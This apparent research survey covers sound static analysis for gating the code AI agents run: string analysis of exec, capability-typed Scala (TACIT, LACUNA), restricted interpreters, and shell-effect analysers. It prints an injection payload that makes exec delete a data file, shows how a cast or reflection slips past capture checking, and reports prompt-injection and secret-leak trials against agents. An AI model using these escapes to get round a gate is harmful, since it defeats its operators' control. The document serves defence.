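Arceri and colleagues ran a similar test in their own small language. The string was either `a := a + 1;` or `b := b + 1;`, depending on the sign of a number. TAJS recorded only that the value was a string, and stopped with an error at the call. SEA produced a program that might perform either assignment.

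The choice of summary matters more for code than for most other values. *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction* (2021) gives the example of a string that is either `a:=0` or `a:=1`. A summary that can hold two strings keeps both, but one that records only how a string begins reduces them to "`a:=`, then anything". A known beginning can be enough for a file name, since it may identify the folder, but it is useless for code because "anything" can include a second statement that deletes a file.

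### When part of the string comes from input

SEA does not give up on unknown input altogether. It represents the input by an automaton that accepts every string, and keeps the known text around it. Whether this helps depends on which characters the input may contain. In the next script, `name` comes from the first column of data.csv:

```python
exec('path = "out/' + name + '.csv"')
```

If `name` is `march`, the line sets `path` to `out/march.csv`. But the automaton has a loop in the middle that accepts any character, including a quotation mark. Someone who can edit data.csv could supply a name that turns the string into this:

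```python
path = "out/x"; __import__("os").remove("data.csv"); y = ".csv"
```

The known text still appears at both ends, but the code between them deletes the data file. Because the input can contain any statement, the automaton accepts programs with every possible effect, and the analyser must return ⊤.

One extra condition changes the result:

```python
if name.isalnum():
    exec('path = "out/' + name + '.csv"')
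```

`isalnum` is true only if the name contains only letters and digits, so an analyser with a rule for it can remove all other characters from the automaton's loop. The name can then no longer close the quotation, and every string the automaton accepts is a single assignment. The analyser can infer that `path` is `out/`, followed by letters and digits, followed by `.csv`, instead of giving it the value ⊤.

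SEA could not yet produce this result, because the repetition lies inside a statement. Its published procedure for combining characters never follows the same step twice. Given a loop that adds fives to a number, it would produce `x := 5;` and `x := 55;` but not `x := 555;`. Taken literally, the procedure makes the method unsound for such strings, despite the theorem in the paper. In our example, it would consider only very short names. The 2021 paper handles strings of this form, treating `x := 5(5)*;` (one or more fives) as an infinite set of programs.

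The simplest remedy is to write `path = "out/" + name + ".csv"` without `exec`. A name such as `../data` could still direct the write to data.csv, so the analyser would have to report a write to an unknown file ending in .csv. But the name could no longer run code, and that report is much narrower than ⊤.

### Lost precision, and the cases that need ⊤

SEA loses precision on loops in the script because of widening, which merges states of the automaton that accept the same strings up to a chosen length. A longer length gives a more precise result but takes more time. In one test, the script builds the string `x := x + 1; x := x + 1;` in a loop. After widening, the automaton accepts one or more repetitions of the assignment, so the synthesised program may keep adding 1 forever.

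Losing the number of repetitions often makes no difference to a check on effects, because Ê(p) is a set and writing the same file twice adds no more to it than writing it once. Merged states do cause a problem if they join the beginning of one statement to the end of another. A script that builds one statement to read data.csv and another to delete a temporary file could then appear to delete data.csv, which would be a false alarm rather than a missed effect.

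An analyser can sometimes recover a disguised string. Arceri and colleagues show a template for an attack on Android phones that hides the method name `open` in a long string of random-looking letters. The program deletes certain letters and takes four characters from the remainder. Everything needed to build the name is in the program's text, so an analyser with rules for these two operations can recover it. If the program instead downloads the string, or uses an operation for which the analyser has no rule, the summary becomes "any string" and the answer becomes ⊤.

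Strings that run other strings raise a further difficulty:

```python
x = "exec(x)"
exec(x)
```

The string runs itself, so an analyser that followed each call would never finish. SEA guarantees soundness only up to a fixed depth of nesting. Arceri and colleagues suggest that beyond this depth the analyser could treat every variable whose name appears in the string as unknown. That might be enough for analysing variables, but a gate also has to account for effects. At the depth limit it must return ⊤, because it has not examined the code nested any deeper.

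SEA is a proof of concept. Its language has numbers, strings, conditions and loops, but no functions or objects. The researchers ran more than 100 tests on small programs. String analysis time grew roughly in line with program size, while analysing the synthesised code took increasingly long. A version for Python would need rules for the many string operations that real scripts use and for the language features SEA leaves out.

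### Python without `exec`

A Python program can be hard to analyse even if it never runs a string. These four features are all part of everyday Python:

```python
write = getattr(report, "write_" + kind)   # finds a method by a computed name
tools = importlib.import_module(plugin)    # loads a module by a computed name
Report.save = save_quietly                 # changes a method while running

@retry                                     # replaces save with retry(save)
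def save(total):
    ...
```

The `getattr` line resembles a reflective call in Java. If the analyser can establish the class of `report` and that nothing has added methods to it, the candidates are the methods whose names begin with `write_`. This list is finite even if `kind` comes from a user. The list is much less useful when the entire name comes from input and the object is Python's `os` module, because the candidates then include functions that delete files and start other programs.

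Importing a module runs all the statements at its top level, much as looking up a Java class runs its initialiser. For example, importing `antigravity` from Python's standard library opens a web page. If `plugin` comes from a settings file, the script may load any module that Python can find, including one that somebody has placed in the same folder. Unless all of these modules are known, the analyser has to return ⊤.

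The assignment to `Report.save` changes the method for every `Report` object, including those that other modules use. An analyser that has read the assignment can take it into account. If the script instead calls `setattr(Report, name, save_quietly)` with an unknown `name`, any method of the class may be `save_quietly`. The analyser must consider both the original method and `save_quietly` at every call to a method of `Report`. This makes Ê(p) larger but does not by itself require ⊤.

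A decorator, such as `@retry`, is a function that takes another function and returns a replacement. Applying `@retry` to a function `save` involves no computed name, so the analyser can treat it as `save = retry(save)`. But `retry` often comes from a library, and without the library's source or a trusted summary of it, the analyser cannot determine what a call to `save` will do.

There is little evidence on how often Python programs use such features. According to Richards and colleagues, an older study by Holkner and Harland found that Python programs used dynamic features mostly during start-up and less during their main work. The study also found some uses of `eval`, but it covered too few programs to support general conclusions. For a large server program, this pattern would let an analyser concentrate on the start-up phase. It helps less with an agent's script of a dozen lines, which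 may finish in the time a server needs to start.

Call graphs for Python are also incomplete. PyCG, a call-graph builder that Salis and colleagues presented in 2021, had a precision of about 99% but a recall of about 70% on real packages, so its graphs missed about three in ten real calls. A gate needs high recall more than high precision, because a missing call can hide an `exec`. A builder could close these gaps by returning ⊤ for every call it cannot resolve, but soundy analysers try to avoid doing this.

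### The cost in rejected scripts

Let u be the share of harmless scripts in which the analyser finds a reachable construct that it cannot resolve. Unless D permits everything, the analyser rejects at least this share of harmless scripts. More precise string analysis reduces u, but a sound analyser cannot ignore any of the remaining cases.

Libraries can make u large even if the scripts themselves are simple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one module in 20 contains an unresolved construct that its users can reach, and that a script uses ten modules, directly or through other modules. If the modules are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them causes a rejection is

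1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Four in ten harmless scripts would fail, even though 95% of the modules cause no problems. Trusted summaries for the most common libraries would make such failures much rarer.

Nobody appears to have measured u for scripts that agents write or run. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) warns that code analysis has to consider every possible input and may therefore reject harmless calls to an agent's tools. A proper measurement would run a sound analyser on a large sample of scripts written by agents and count how often it returned ⊤ for a harmless one. Searching the scripts for the word `exec` would not be enough, because it would count calls that string analysis could resolve and miss constructs inside libraries.

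The result would also depend on what happens after a rejection. An agent that learns which line caused the ⊤ can often rewrite it, such as by using `json.loads` instead of `eval`, or a table of permitted functions instead of `getattr`. The gate then analyses the new script from the beginning, so it does not have to trust the agent's repair. If the construct is inside a library, the agent can only look for another library or do without one. Some languages avoid the problem by removing `eval`.

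## Languages without reflection: Scala's safe mode for code that agents write

A language designer can make this work unnecessary by leaving out reflection or allowing it only in a form that an analyser can bound. The agent then has to write its scripts in that language.

The tricks that hide `eval` from a text search in Python depend on features that a language designer can remove. If a program cannot look anything up by a computed name, the compiler can determine which definition each name refers to. It can then reject every script that mentions a forbidden construct, without checking whether any run reaches it.

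### A JavaScript subset in which `eval` must name its variables

*Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (Taly, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2011) defined a subset of JavaScript called SESlight. Websites often ran advertisements and small applications from other companies inside their pages. A site could give this foreign code a single object, the API, whose methods allowed limited access to the page. For example, the site might keep a log in an array and hand out an object whose only method adds an entry. The site's owner needed to know whether the foreign code could still get access to the array and read the log.

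The researchers started from JavaScript's strict mode, standardised in 2009, in which the text determines which declaration each variable refers to. Two problems remained. Any code could alter the built-in objects that the site's own code relied on, and nobody could tell in advance which variables the code inside an `eval` would use. SESlight freezes the built-in objects, apart from the global object that holds a page's variables. It also requires every `eval` to list the outside variables that the string may use:

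```javascript
eval("var x = y + z", "y", "z")
```

When the program reaches this call, it parses the string and runs it only if the string uses no outside variables except `y` and `z`.

The list lets the analyser give a more precise answer than ⊤ without knowing exactly what the string does. The analyser can assume that the string could do anything with objects reachable from `y` and `z`, but doesn't touch any others. The researchers treat all the foreign code in the same way, as one `eval` that may use the API, so their analysis doesn't need to see that code. They proved that if their tool, ENCAP, finds an API safe, no SESlight program can use it to obtain a direct reference to a protected object.

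The researchers tried ENCAP on ADsafe, Yahoo's library for shielding web pages from advertisements. ADsafe had about 1,700 lines and had already been scrutinized for several years, including with automated analysis. In under six minutes, ENCAP found that two methods could leak the object representing the whole page. The researchers confirmed the flaw in ordinary browsers, and Yahoo adopted their fix immediately. ENCAP then proved the repaired library safe, using some annotations about property names. On part of Google's Caja framework, ENCAP raised many false alarms because it merged the results of all calls to one common function.

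The proof applies to SESlight, which no browser implemented. Taly and colleagues wrote a start-up script that imitates SESlight in strict mode, but did not prove the imitation correct.

### Capabilities and capture checking

SESlight limits which objects foreign code can reach. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues at EPFL, March 2026) applies the same idea to agents and puts the limits into types. It presents TACIT, a server that compiles the Scala 3 code an agent sends and runs it only if compilation succeeds. The code can affect the outside world only through TACIT's library.

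In this system a capability is an ordinary value, such as an object that represents a file, and code needs the value to cause the effect. Suppose that the report script receives two capabilities: `source`, whose only method reads data.csv, and `target`, whose only method writes out/summary.csv. This function saves the total:

```scala
val save = (total: String) => target.write("total," + total)
```

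Scala's capture checker, which is part of the compiler, processes it in three steps:

1. It collects the capabilities that the function's body uses. `total` is a plain string, so the set is {target}.
2. It records this set in the function's type, `String ->{target} Unit`. The function takes a string, returns nothing of interest, and can use `target` but no other capability.
3. Wherever the program passes `save` on, the checker compares the set with what the receiving code permits. A parameter of type `String -> Unit` permits no capabilities, so the compiler rejects `save` there. A parameter of type `String => Unit` permits any.

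The recorded set, called a capture set, is an over-approximation, because it would still be {target} if the function used `target` only in a branch that never runs. The capture set corresponds to Ê(p), and the receiving code's type corresponds to D. Step 3 is therefore the test Ê(p) ⊆ D, applied to each function instead of once to the whole script.

When a function receives another function as an argument, the argument's type specifies which capabilities the received function may use. The compiler can therefore check each function separately, without a call graph of the whole program, even when functions call themselves or pass other functions as arguments.

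Types also limit how long a permission lasts. TACIT's `requestFileSystem("/work")` gives a block of code access to the files in `/work`. If the block returned a function that used this access, the function's type would have to name a capability that does not exist outside the block, so the program would not compile.

That capability covers reading, writing and deleting everything in the folder, and the library checks paths only while the program runs. The compiler therefore cannot distinguish a script that writes out/summary.csv from one that deletes data.csv. Narrower capabilities such as `source` and `target` would match D exactly, but somebody has to write them.

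Capture sets are most useful for protecting secrets. TACIT returns the text of a confidential file inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the text only with the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions (those with an empty capture set) and puts the result in a new wrapper. For instance, the code can count the words in a secret report but cannot print or send those words. In one experiment, an agent called `println` inside `map` to display a key, and the compiler rejected the program because printing requires a capability.

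### The six restrictions of safe mode

Ordinary Scala has several ways around the capture checker. Scala's reference documentation calls them essential in some situations but says that unreviewed code from agents should not have them. Safe mode, which a program switches on with one line, imposes six restrictions:

1. No unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
2. No use of the module `caps.unsafe`, which contains ways to escape capture tracking.
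3. No `@unchecked` annotations, which tell the compiler to skip a check.
4. No reflection at run time.
5. Capture checking must be on, including the tracking of changes to stored data. Types must also state whether a value may be null, meaning absent.
6. No global objects or functions, unless they are implemented safely themselves.

A cast tells the compiler to treat a value as if it had another type:

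```scala
val disguised = save.asInstanceOf[String -> Unit]
```

`disguised` is still the function that writes to the file, but its type now has an empty capture set. The compiler would accept it as an argument to `map`, and the secret would end up in out/summary.csv. An unchecked pattern match can also give a value a false type in this way.

With reflection, there may be no capability in the text for the compiler to record. This function uses the Java class `CsvReport` from the earlier example:

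```scala
val hidden = (total: String) =>
  Class.forName("CsvReport")
    .getMethod("write", classOf[String])
    .invoke(null, total)
```

The body contains strings and calls to Java's reflection library, but no capability, so its capture set would be empty even though the function writes a file. An analyser that tracks strings could resolve this call, since both names are constants, but safe mode doesn't try. It rejects the program even if nothing ever calls `hidden`.

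Without the fifth restriction, a supposedly pure function could copy a secret into a shared variable, and later code could send it away. The sixth is necessary because a direct call to `CsvReport.write` would write the file without a capability, just as the reflective call does. According to Scala's release notes, safe code may use global functions only if they are known to be safe or someone has explicitly reviewed them. Most of the standard library qualifies, but its global print functions do not.

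A script passes Metere's Method A only if no run of it can reach a reflective construct. A program that compiles in safe mode contains no reflective constructs, although the approved libraries it calls may. Banning these constructs produces more false alarms than reachability analysis would. For example, the version of the report script with `DEBUG = False` would fail because of an `exec` that never runs. But the compiler reports the offending line, and an agent can usually delete dead code easily.

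Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the type system underlying capture checking, but a further argument is still needed to show that safe mode delivers the promised properties. Odersky and colleagues claim less than VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction*, which overstates what has been proved by saying that a program which passes compilation is "guaranteed to execute safely".

### Experiments with TACIT

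The researchers first tested whether agents would leak secrets. They set up a software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of twelve ordinary tasks with ten prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in files that the agent reads), for a total of 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once in plain text.

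| Trials without a leak | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The wrapper did not stop the agents from doing useful work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. The researchers suspect that Claude's lower score without the wrapper is partly an artefact, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

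The perfect security scores are expected from the design, since the agent never receives the secret text. They are good evidence that the implementation works but provide little evidence about the six restrictions, because only the wrapper changed between the two conditions and the rejected programs printed in the paper contain no casts or reflection. A harder test would have a model look for holes in safe mode itself.

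The researchers also ran AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests covering banking, office work, the chat service Slack and travel. The scoring program counted one of 1,926 attacks on two models as successful. In that case, the agent had booked the correct hotel, but it quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, and the program looked for that name.

Another experiment measured whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their jobs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, each agent either called tools in the usual way or wrote Scala programs that called them. The scores are averages over ten runs of each task:

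| Tasks solved | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better in all six comparisons, which the researchers attribute to clearer data types and helpful error messages. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs failed to compile at first, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five bugs.

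### LACUNA: compiling a string before running it

In May 2026 the same group brought `eval` back in a safer form with *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It lets a Scala program contain calls such as `agent[Int]("add up the second column")`. When the program reaches the call, a model writes Scala code for the task. The system inserts this code at that point in the program's source, compiles it with the same checks as the code around it, and runs it only if it compiles and its result has the requested type, here a whole number. If compilation fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

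SEA, the analyser for strings of code, had to account for every string that might reach an `eval`. LACUNA checks only the actual string, once it exists. The surrounding program can be checked without the string because, with capture checking on, the new code can use only the capabilities available at that point, much as an `eval` in SESlight can use only the variables on its list.

LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance remains 100. Python's `exec` would have done the subtraction before detecting the mistake. However, the effects of earlier pieces remain when a later piece fails, so LACUNA does not give the all-or-nothing result of checking a complete script in advance.

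Zhao and colleagues name two constructs that Scala's type system doesn't catch, reflection and starting an external process directly. Ordinary Scala code can use either without holding a capability. Safe mode forbids both, and the researchers recommend it for agents. They write that without safe mode, operators must treat the model's code like any other untrusted code.

LACUNA's results on τ²-bench are weaker than TACIT's. With deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, while an agent using ordinary tool calls solved 90.0%. The abstract describes this as "on par", which is generous. A smaller model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 3.2% of the smaller model's code for retail tasks but 89% for telephone support. LACUNA also changes how an agent organises a conversation, so the language may not account for the whole gap.

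In the AgentDojo tests, 8 of 1,898 attacks on LACUNA succeeded. The researchers explain that types do not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability the task needs. For example, if an agent may send email, the compiler accepts code that sends an email with the wrong contents.

### Python interpreters that leave constructs out

A developer who wants agents to keep writing Python can restrict the interpreter instead. An interpreter contains code for each construct it supports, so if it has none for `import`, a script cannot load modules. If it provides no function named `eval`, then `number = eval` fails, and so does looking the function up by joining "ev" to "al". A construct that the interpreter's developers forgot does not work, whereas a pattern scanner treats any construct missing from its patterns as harmless.

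This alone does not limit what a script can do to the outside world. That depends on the functions that the interpreter provides. If these can only read data.csv and write out/summary.csv, every script satisfies E(p) ⊆ D without further analysis. The interpreter must also keep scripts from reaching its own internals. An interpreter written in Python could accidentally give a script an object that lets it reach full Python. This mistake should be less likely in an interpreter written in another language, such as Monty, which the company Pydantic wrote in Rust.

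CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, runs agents' code in an interpreter of this kind. As Odersky and colleagues describe it, its Python subset does not let scripts define functions, recursive or otherwise. The interpreter also tracks where each piece of data came from while the script runs. The EPFL group compared its own AgentDojo results with those published for CaMeL:

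| Tasks completed | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

CaMeL scores higher in six of the eight pairs, once by more than 28 points, though the group calls the two systems' scores comparable. CaMeL's restrictions evidently do not prevent good results on such tasks, although its 1.4% on travel suggests that some models perform poorly with it. The two systems also differ in many ways besides language, so the table does not show whether Scala or restricted Python suits agents better.

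Scala's compiler checks the whole script for unsupported syntax and missing names before the first line runs. A restricted interpreter may detect an unsupported construct only when the script reaches it, after earlier lines have already changed files. The interpreter could first search the whole script for unsupported syntax, but that search would not catch a missing function such as `eval`, whose name looks like any other. The interpreter would also have to check names in advance.

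### What the compiler leaves unproven

A library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which exempts it from safe mode's restrictions. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that stores the results of a pure function to avoid computing them twice. The cache changes a hidden variable, which safe mode would normally forbid. Its author has to verify that nobody can observe these changes, because the compiler does not check this. The proof therefore depends on such modules as much as Method A's proof depends on its hand-written table.

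TACIT itself depends on such a promise. Its function `chat` sends text to a second, trusted model, which runs in a separate program. The type system nevertheless treats the call as pure so that agents can use it to summarise secrets. A secret stays safe only if the separate program keeps no record of it for later requests, which the type system cannot check.

Exceptions can carry information too. If a pure function divides by zero whenever a secret begins with A, anyone who sees the error learns the first letter. Safe mode allows exceptions because they can arise almost anywhere, for instance when memory runs out. TACIT catches them at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can put inside the `Classified` wrapper. The agent then learns nothing, but the user sees only an empty result. In the AgentDojo tests, agents therefore have instructions never to raise exceptions inside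 `map`.

A function can also reveal a secret by taking longer for some values than for others, and TACIT does not prevent this. The types also do not guarantee that a program ends or stays within its allotted memory. LACUNA limits how deeply calls to the model can nest and how often the model can retry, but the user has to choose these limits, and a low limit can stop a legitimate task.

The compiler may contain errors as well. The machine-checked proofs cover a mathematical model of the type system, but TACIT relies on the actual compiler, which is a much larger program. A mistake in the compiler could make it accept a function that writes files as pure. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". This is a weakness, even if errors become rarer with use, because the whole guarantee depends on capture checking.

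### Existing libraries and languages

Safe mode is limited by agents' reliance on existing software. The skills in public registries contain Python and shell scripts, which a Scala compiler cannot check. Even a Scala script in safe mode cannot call an arbitrary library directly. Somebody must review the library or write a wrapper that offers its functions through capabilities.

TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and the airline and retail wrappers have a few hundred lines each, roughly as much as the tool descriptions they replace. Writing wrappers is manageable for a company whose agent uses the same 20 tools every day, but much less practical for an agent that needs a different data library for each request. According to Scala Days' *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*, EPFL and VirtusLab are building a general-purpose agent on TACIT. That project should show how well the wrappers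 work for a wider range of tasks.

Switching to another established language would not help much at present. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language whose types track capabilities, though "production-ready" seems hard to reconcile with the documentation's warning. Haskell can express pure functions but has no built-in capabilities of this kind, and older capability languages such as E enforce them only at run time.

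Models' ability to write the restricted language is a smaller worry. TACIT's τ²-bench results show that several models can write it without losing performance, even though they have seen little Scala with capture checking in training. LACUNA's results show that a weak model can fail badly. Such failures waste time and leave tasks unfinished, but they don't compromise safety, since rejected code never runs.

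These successes came mostly on tasks for which the researchers had already wrapped every action the agent needed. They show that models can write the language, but they don't establish that agents can manage without unapproved libraries. SWE-bench Lite is closer to open-ended work, and the agent fixed only five fewer bugs there. But the bugs come from Python projects, so the agent must start Python as an external command to run a project's tests. TACIT can restrict which commands the agent starts, but the Scala compiler proves nothing about what those commands do.

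## Shell commands: effects that happen inside other programs

Coding agents use the shell, the operating system's command interpreter, to search files, run tests and start scripts. Suppose that the report script is in a file named report.py, and that an agent starts it like this:

```sh
cd "$PROJECT"
rm -f out/*.csv
python3 report.py
```

The first line changes to the project's folder, the second deletes old summaries, and the third runs the report script. The lines contain no `eval` or other reflective construct, but an analyser still cannot determine from the text which folder they work in or which files they delete. The code that deletes the files is in another program.

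### Words that change before a command runs

Before the shell starts a command, it expands the command's words, using the current values of variables, the files that exist and the output of other programs. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, distinguish seven mechanisms. Applied to the report, they could work like this:

| Mechanism | Word in the script | Possible result |
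|---|---|---|
| Tilde expansion | `~/out` | /home/ana/out |
| Parameter expansion | `$PROJECT` | /work/sales |
| Command substitution | `$(date +%Y)` | 2026 |
| Arithmetic expansion | `$((n + 1))` | 8 |
| Field splitting | `$name` | two words, "my" and "report" |
| Pathname expansion | `out/*.csv` | out/full.csv and out/summary.csv |
| Quote removal | `"$name"` | one word, "my report" |

In the last example of field splitting, `name` holds "my report", so a script that runs `rm $name` without quotation marks tries to delete two files, `my` and `report`, instead of the one the programmer meant. Expansion can also change a command's options. Running `rm *` in a folder that contains a file named `-r` deletes folders as well, because `rm` treats that name as an option.

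Systems that speed up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel have the same difficulty. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, point out that expansion often depends on the current state of the shell and the file system. Their compiler therefore works while the script is running, when it can look up that state.

An analyser can still bound some expansions in advance. For `out/*.csv` it doesn't need a list of the actual files, because the pattern "any file in out/ whose name ends in .csv" covers them all. `$PROJECT` is harder, since it could name any folder. If that folder does not exist, `cd` fails, but by default the shell carries on with the next line. It then deletes CSV files in the out/ of whatever folder it was already in, and runs any report.py it finds there. Joining the three commands with `&&`, which runs each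 command only if the one before it succeeded, would prevent this.

### Code that is not in the line

When the shell reaches `rm`, it starts a separate program, which deletes the files. The line contains only that program's name and its arguments. A shell script delegates nearly all of its work to other programs, which may be written in any language and often exist only as compiled code. Python scripts also call code that the analyser cannot read, such as the built-in `open`, but much of what they do is written in the script itself.

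Taken literally, Metere's rule for starting other programs gives ⊤ for `rm`, just as it would for a newly downloaded program, so almost every shell script would fail the analysis.

The rule's exception for a skill's own scripts helps with the third line. If the analyser has already examined report.py, it can assign that script's two effects to the line, reading data.csv and writing out/summary.csv. But both paths are relative to the current folder, which depends on the `cd`. The result also assumes that `python3` runs the expected interpreter, but the shell chooses the interpreter by searching the folders listed in another variable, `PATH`.

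### Specifications for commands

For `rm`, an analyser needs a specification, a description of the command's effects that somebody has written or derived beforehand. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, propose stating it as a precondition and a postcondition:

{a file or folder exists at p} `rm -f -r p` {nothing exists at p, and the exit code is 0}

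A program's exit code is 0 if it succeeds and nonzero if it fails. In abstract interpretation, the specification supplies the command's transfer function. The analyser can then reason about several commands together. For example, if a script runs `rm -r "$1"` and then `cat "$1/config"`, the analyser can prove that the second command always fails, because the first has removed the folder.

A gate needs a more complete specification than a bug-finder does. The postcondition above describes what `rm` does to the path p, but for a gate to check effects, the specification must also guarantee that `rm` does nothing to any other path.

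The same paper proposes types for the text that commands pass to one another. For example, `grep '^out/'` accepts any lines and outputs only lines that begin with "out/". This matters for effects because a script may use such lines as file names:

```sh
grep '^out/' old.txt | xargs rm
```

Here `xargs` turns the lines into arguments for `rm`. It also splits lines at spaces, so `rm` can delete files outside out/, even though the type of `grep` seems to rule this out. If a line contains `out/full.csv data.csv`, `rm` would delete data.csv too. An accurate specification of `xargs` would let the analyser detect this.

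There has been little research on such analysers. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) reports that an early one, ABash, used abstract interpretation and found bugs in several open-source projects, but its developers could not guarantee soundness because the shell is so dynamic.

### SaSh, which assumes the best

The most developed analyser of this kind is SaSh, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues. It looks for errors such as deleting an important folder, overwriting data that nobody has read, or running a command that must fail. Suppose a script empties the report folder like this:

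```sh
old="$(cd "$PROJECT/out" && pwd)"
rm -rf "$old"/*
```

The first line should store the folder's full path in `old`. But if the `cd` fails, `pwd` never runs and `old` is empty. The second line then becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to delete. In 2015, a similar mistake in the updater of a popular games platform deleted several users' files.

SaSh finds the mistake by symbolic execution, which means that it steps through the script with symbols in place of unknown values:

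1. It gives `PROJECT` a symbol that can stand for any text.
2. At `&&` it follows two paths. On one, the `cd` succeeds and `old` holds the folder. On the other, the `cd` fails and `old` is empty.
3. On each path it looks up the specification for `rm -rf`, and records the deletion in a model of the file system.
4. A solver, which is a program for checking whether logical conditions can all hold together, tests whether the deleted paths include a critical one. On the path where `old` is empty they do, so SaSh prints a warning.

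If the programmer puts the deletion inside `if [ "$old" != "" ]`, the dangerous path contradicts the condition and the warning disappears.

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real shell programs with 116 documented bugs. It found 115 of the bugs and gave no false warnings about these bugs in the repaired programs. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that matches patterns in the text, gave a relevant warning for 42. When the researchers rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs without changing the programs' behaviour, SaSh still found all 42 and ShellCheck found none. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when the paper was written.

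These are very good results for a bug-finder, but a script that passes SaSh may still have undeclared effects, because SaSh is optimistic by design. It considers a command's failure only where the script tests for it, so in the three-line example at the start of this section it would ignore a failed `cd "$PROJECT"`. It normally follows a loop for only three rounds. Most importantly, if SaSh has no specification for a command, it treats the command as having no effects, which is the opposite of ⊤. A script that consists of one call to an unknown program would get an empty effect set.

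In their 2025 paper, the researchers said that the proposed approach "provides guarantees about all possible executions, not just a subset". SaSh gives up that guarantee to keep its warnings useful, because almost any script can do damage in some strange environment, and a tool that warned about every such possibility would warn about most uses of `rm`.

A gate could use SaSh's method with the opposite assumptions. It would return ⊤ for every command without a specification and, for every command that can fail, also analyze the path where it fails. The number of harmless scripts it rejected would then depend largely on how many commands have specifications. SaSh comes with a small, handwritten library of them.

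### Specifications from manuals and test runs

Writing specifications by hand is slow because each command has many cases to cover. `rm` behaves differently with `-r`, with `-f` and with both, and the result also depends on whether the path is a file, a folder or missing. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) automates the work. A language model reads the command's manual and lists its options and the type of each argument. Caruca then generates many valid calls, runs each in a sandbox on different arrangements of files, and derives a specification from the recorded effects. For `rm`, it generates 8,749,056 combinations of calls and file arrangements.

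The researchers compared Caruca's specifications with existing handwritten ones for 60 commands and judged Caruca's correct for 59. Caruca also found conditions missing from the handwritten ones. The language model only describes each command's syntax, so a mistake there affects which calls Caruca tries but does not add a false effect to the specification. In a check of 120 commands, the model described 99.7% of options and arguments correctly.

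A mined specification, like a log of reflective calls in Java, covers only what somebody ran. Caruca tries calls with up to four options, which covers 99.998% of the calls in a large collection of scripts from GitHub, but an attacker can use a fifth option. Caruca also never varies environment variables, so it misses any effect that depends on one. Somebody should check its output before a gate relies on it, and any call outside the tested forms should still yield ⊤.

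### One command, two readings

Some checkers for agents, such as *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), estimate a command's risk instead of trying to bound its effects. CARE parses each command and computes a risk score as a weighted sum of four parts, which cover the command's structure, the kind of program, the paths it touches and known dangerous patterns. It allows commands with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. On the main test it reached an F1 score of 85.64% and blocked 0.91% of harmless commands. When the researchers ran attack commands written by language models in a sandbox, with CARE's rules alone as the guard, the rate of actual harm was still 37.33%. So a low score, like a clean scan of a skill, is much weaker evidence than a proof that the command stays within D.

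Even a checker with perfect rules can misjudge a command if it hands the approved text to an ordinary shell, because the shell parses the text again. A proof based on the checker's parse applies to the execution only if the shell's parse agrees with it. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026, Fudan University) tested existing coding agents and found that what the shell did could differ from what the checker had approved.

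Even if the text stays unchanged after the analysis, the checker and the shell can interpret it differently. A checker that parses exactly as the shell does would fix this, but the shell's grammar is intricate, and the two would have to agree on every input. Li avoids the problem by leaving the shell out.

### How ShellPlan works

ShellPlan, which Li describes in the same paper, compiles a command once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then carries it out itself. It accepts only a small subset of Bash, the most common shell language. If a command uses anything outside the subset, ShellPlan escalates it to a person for a decision.

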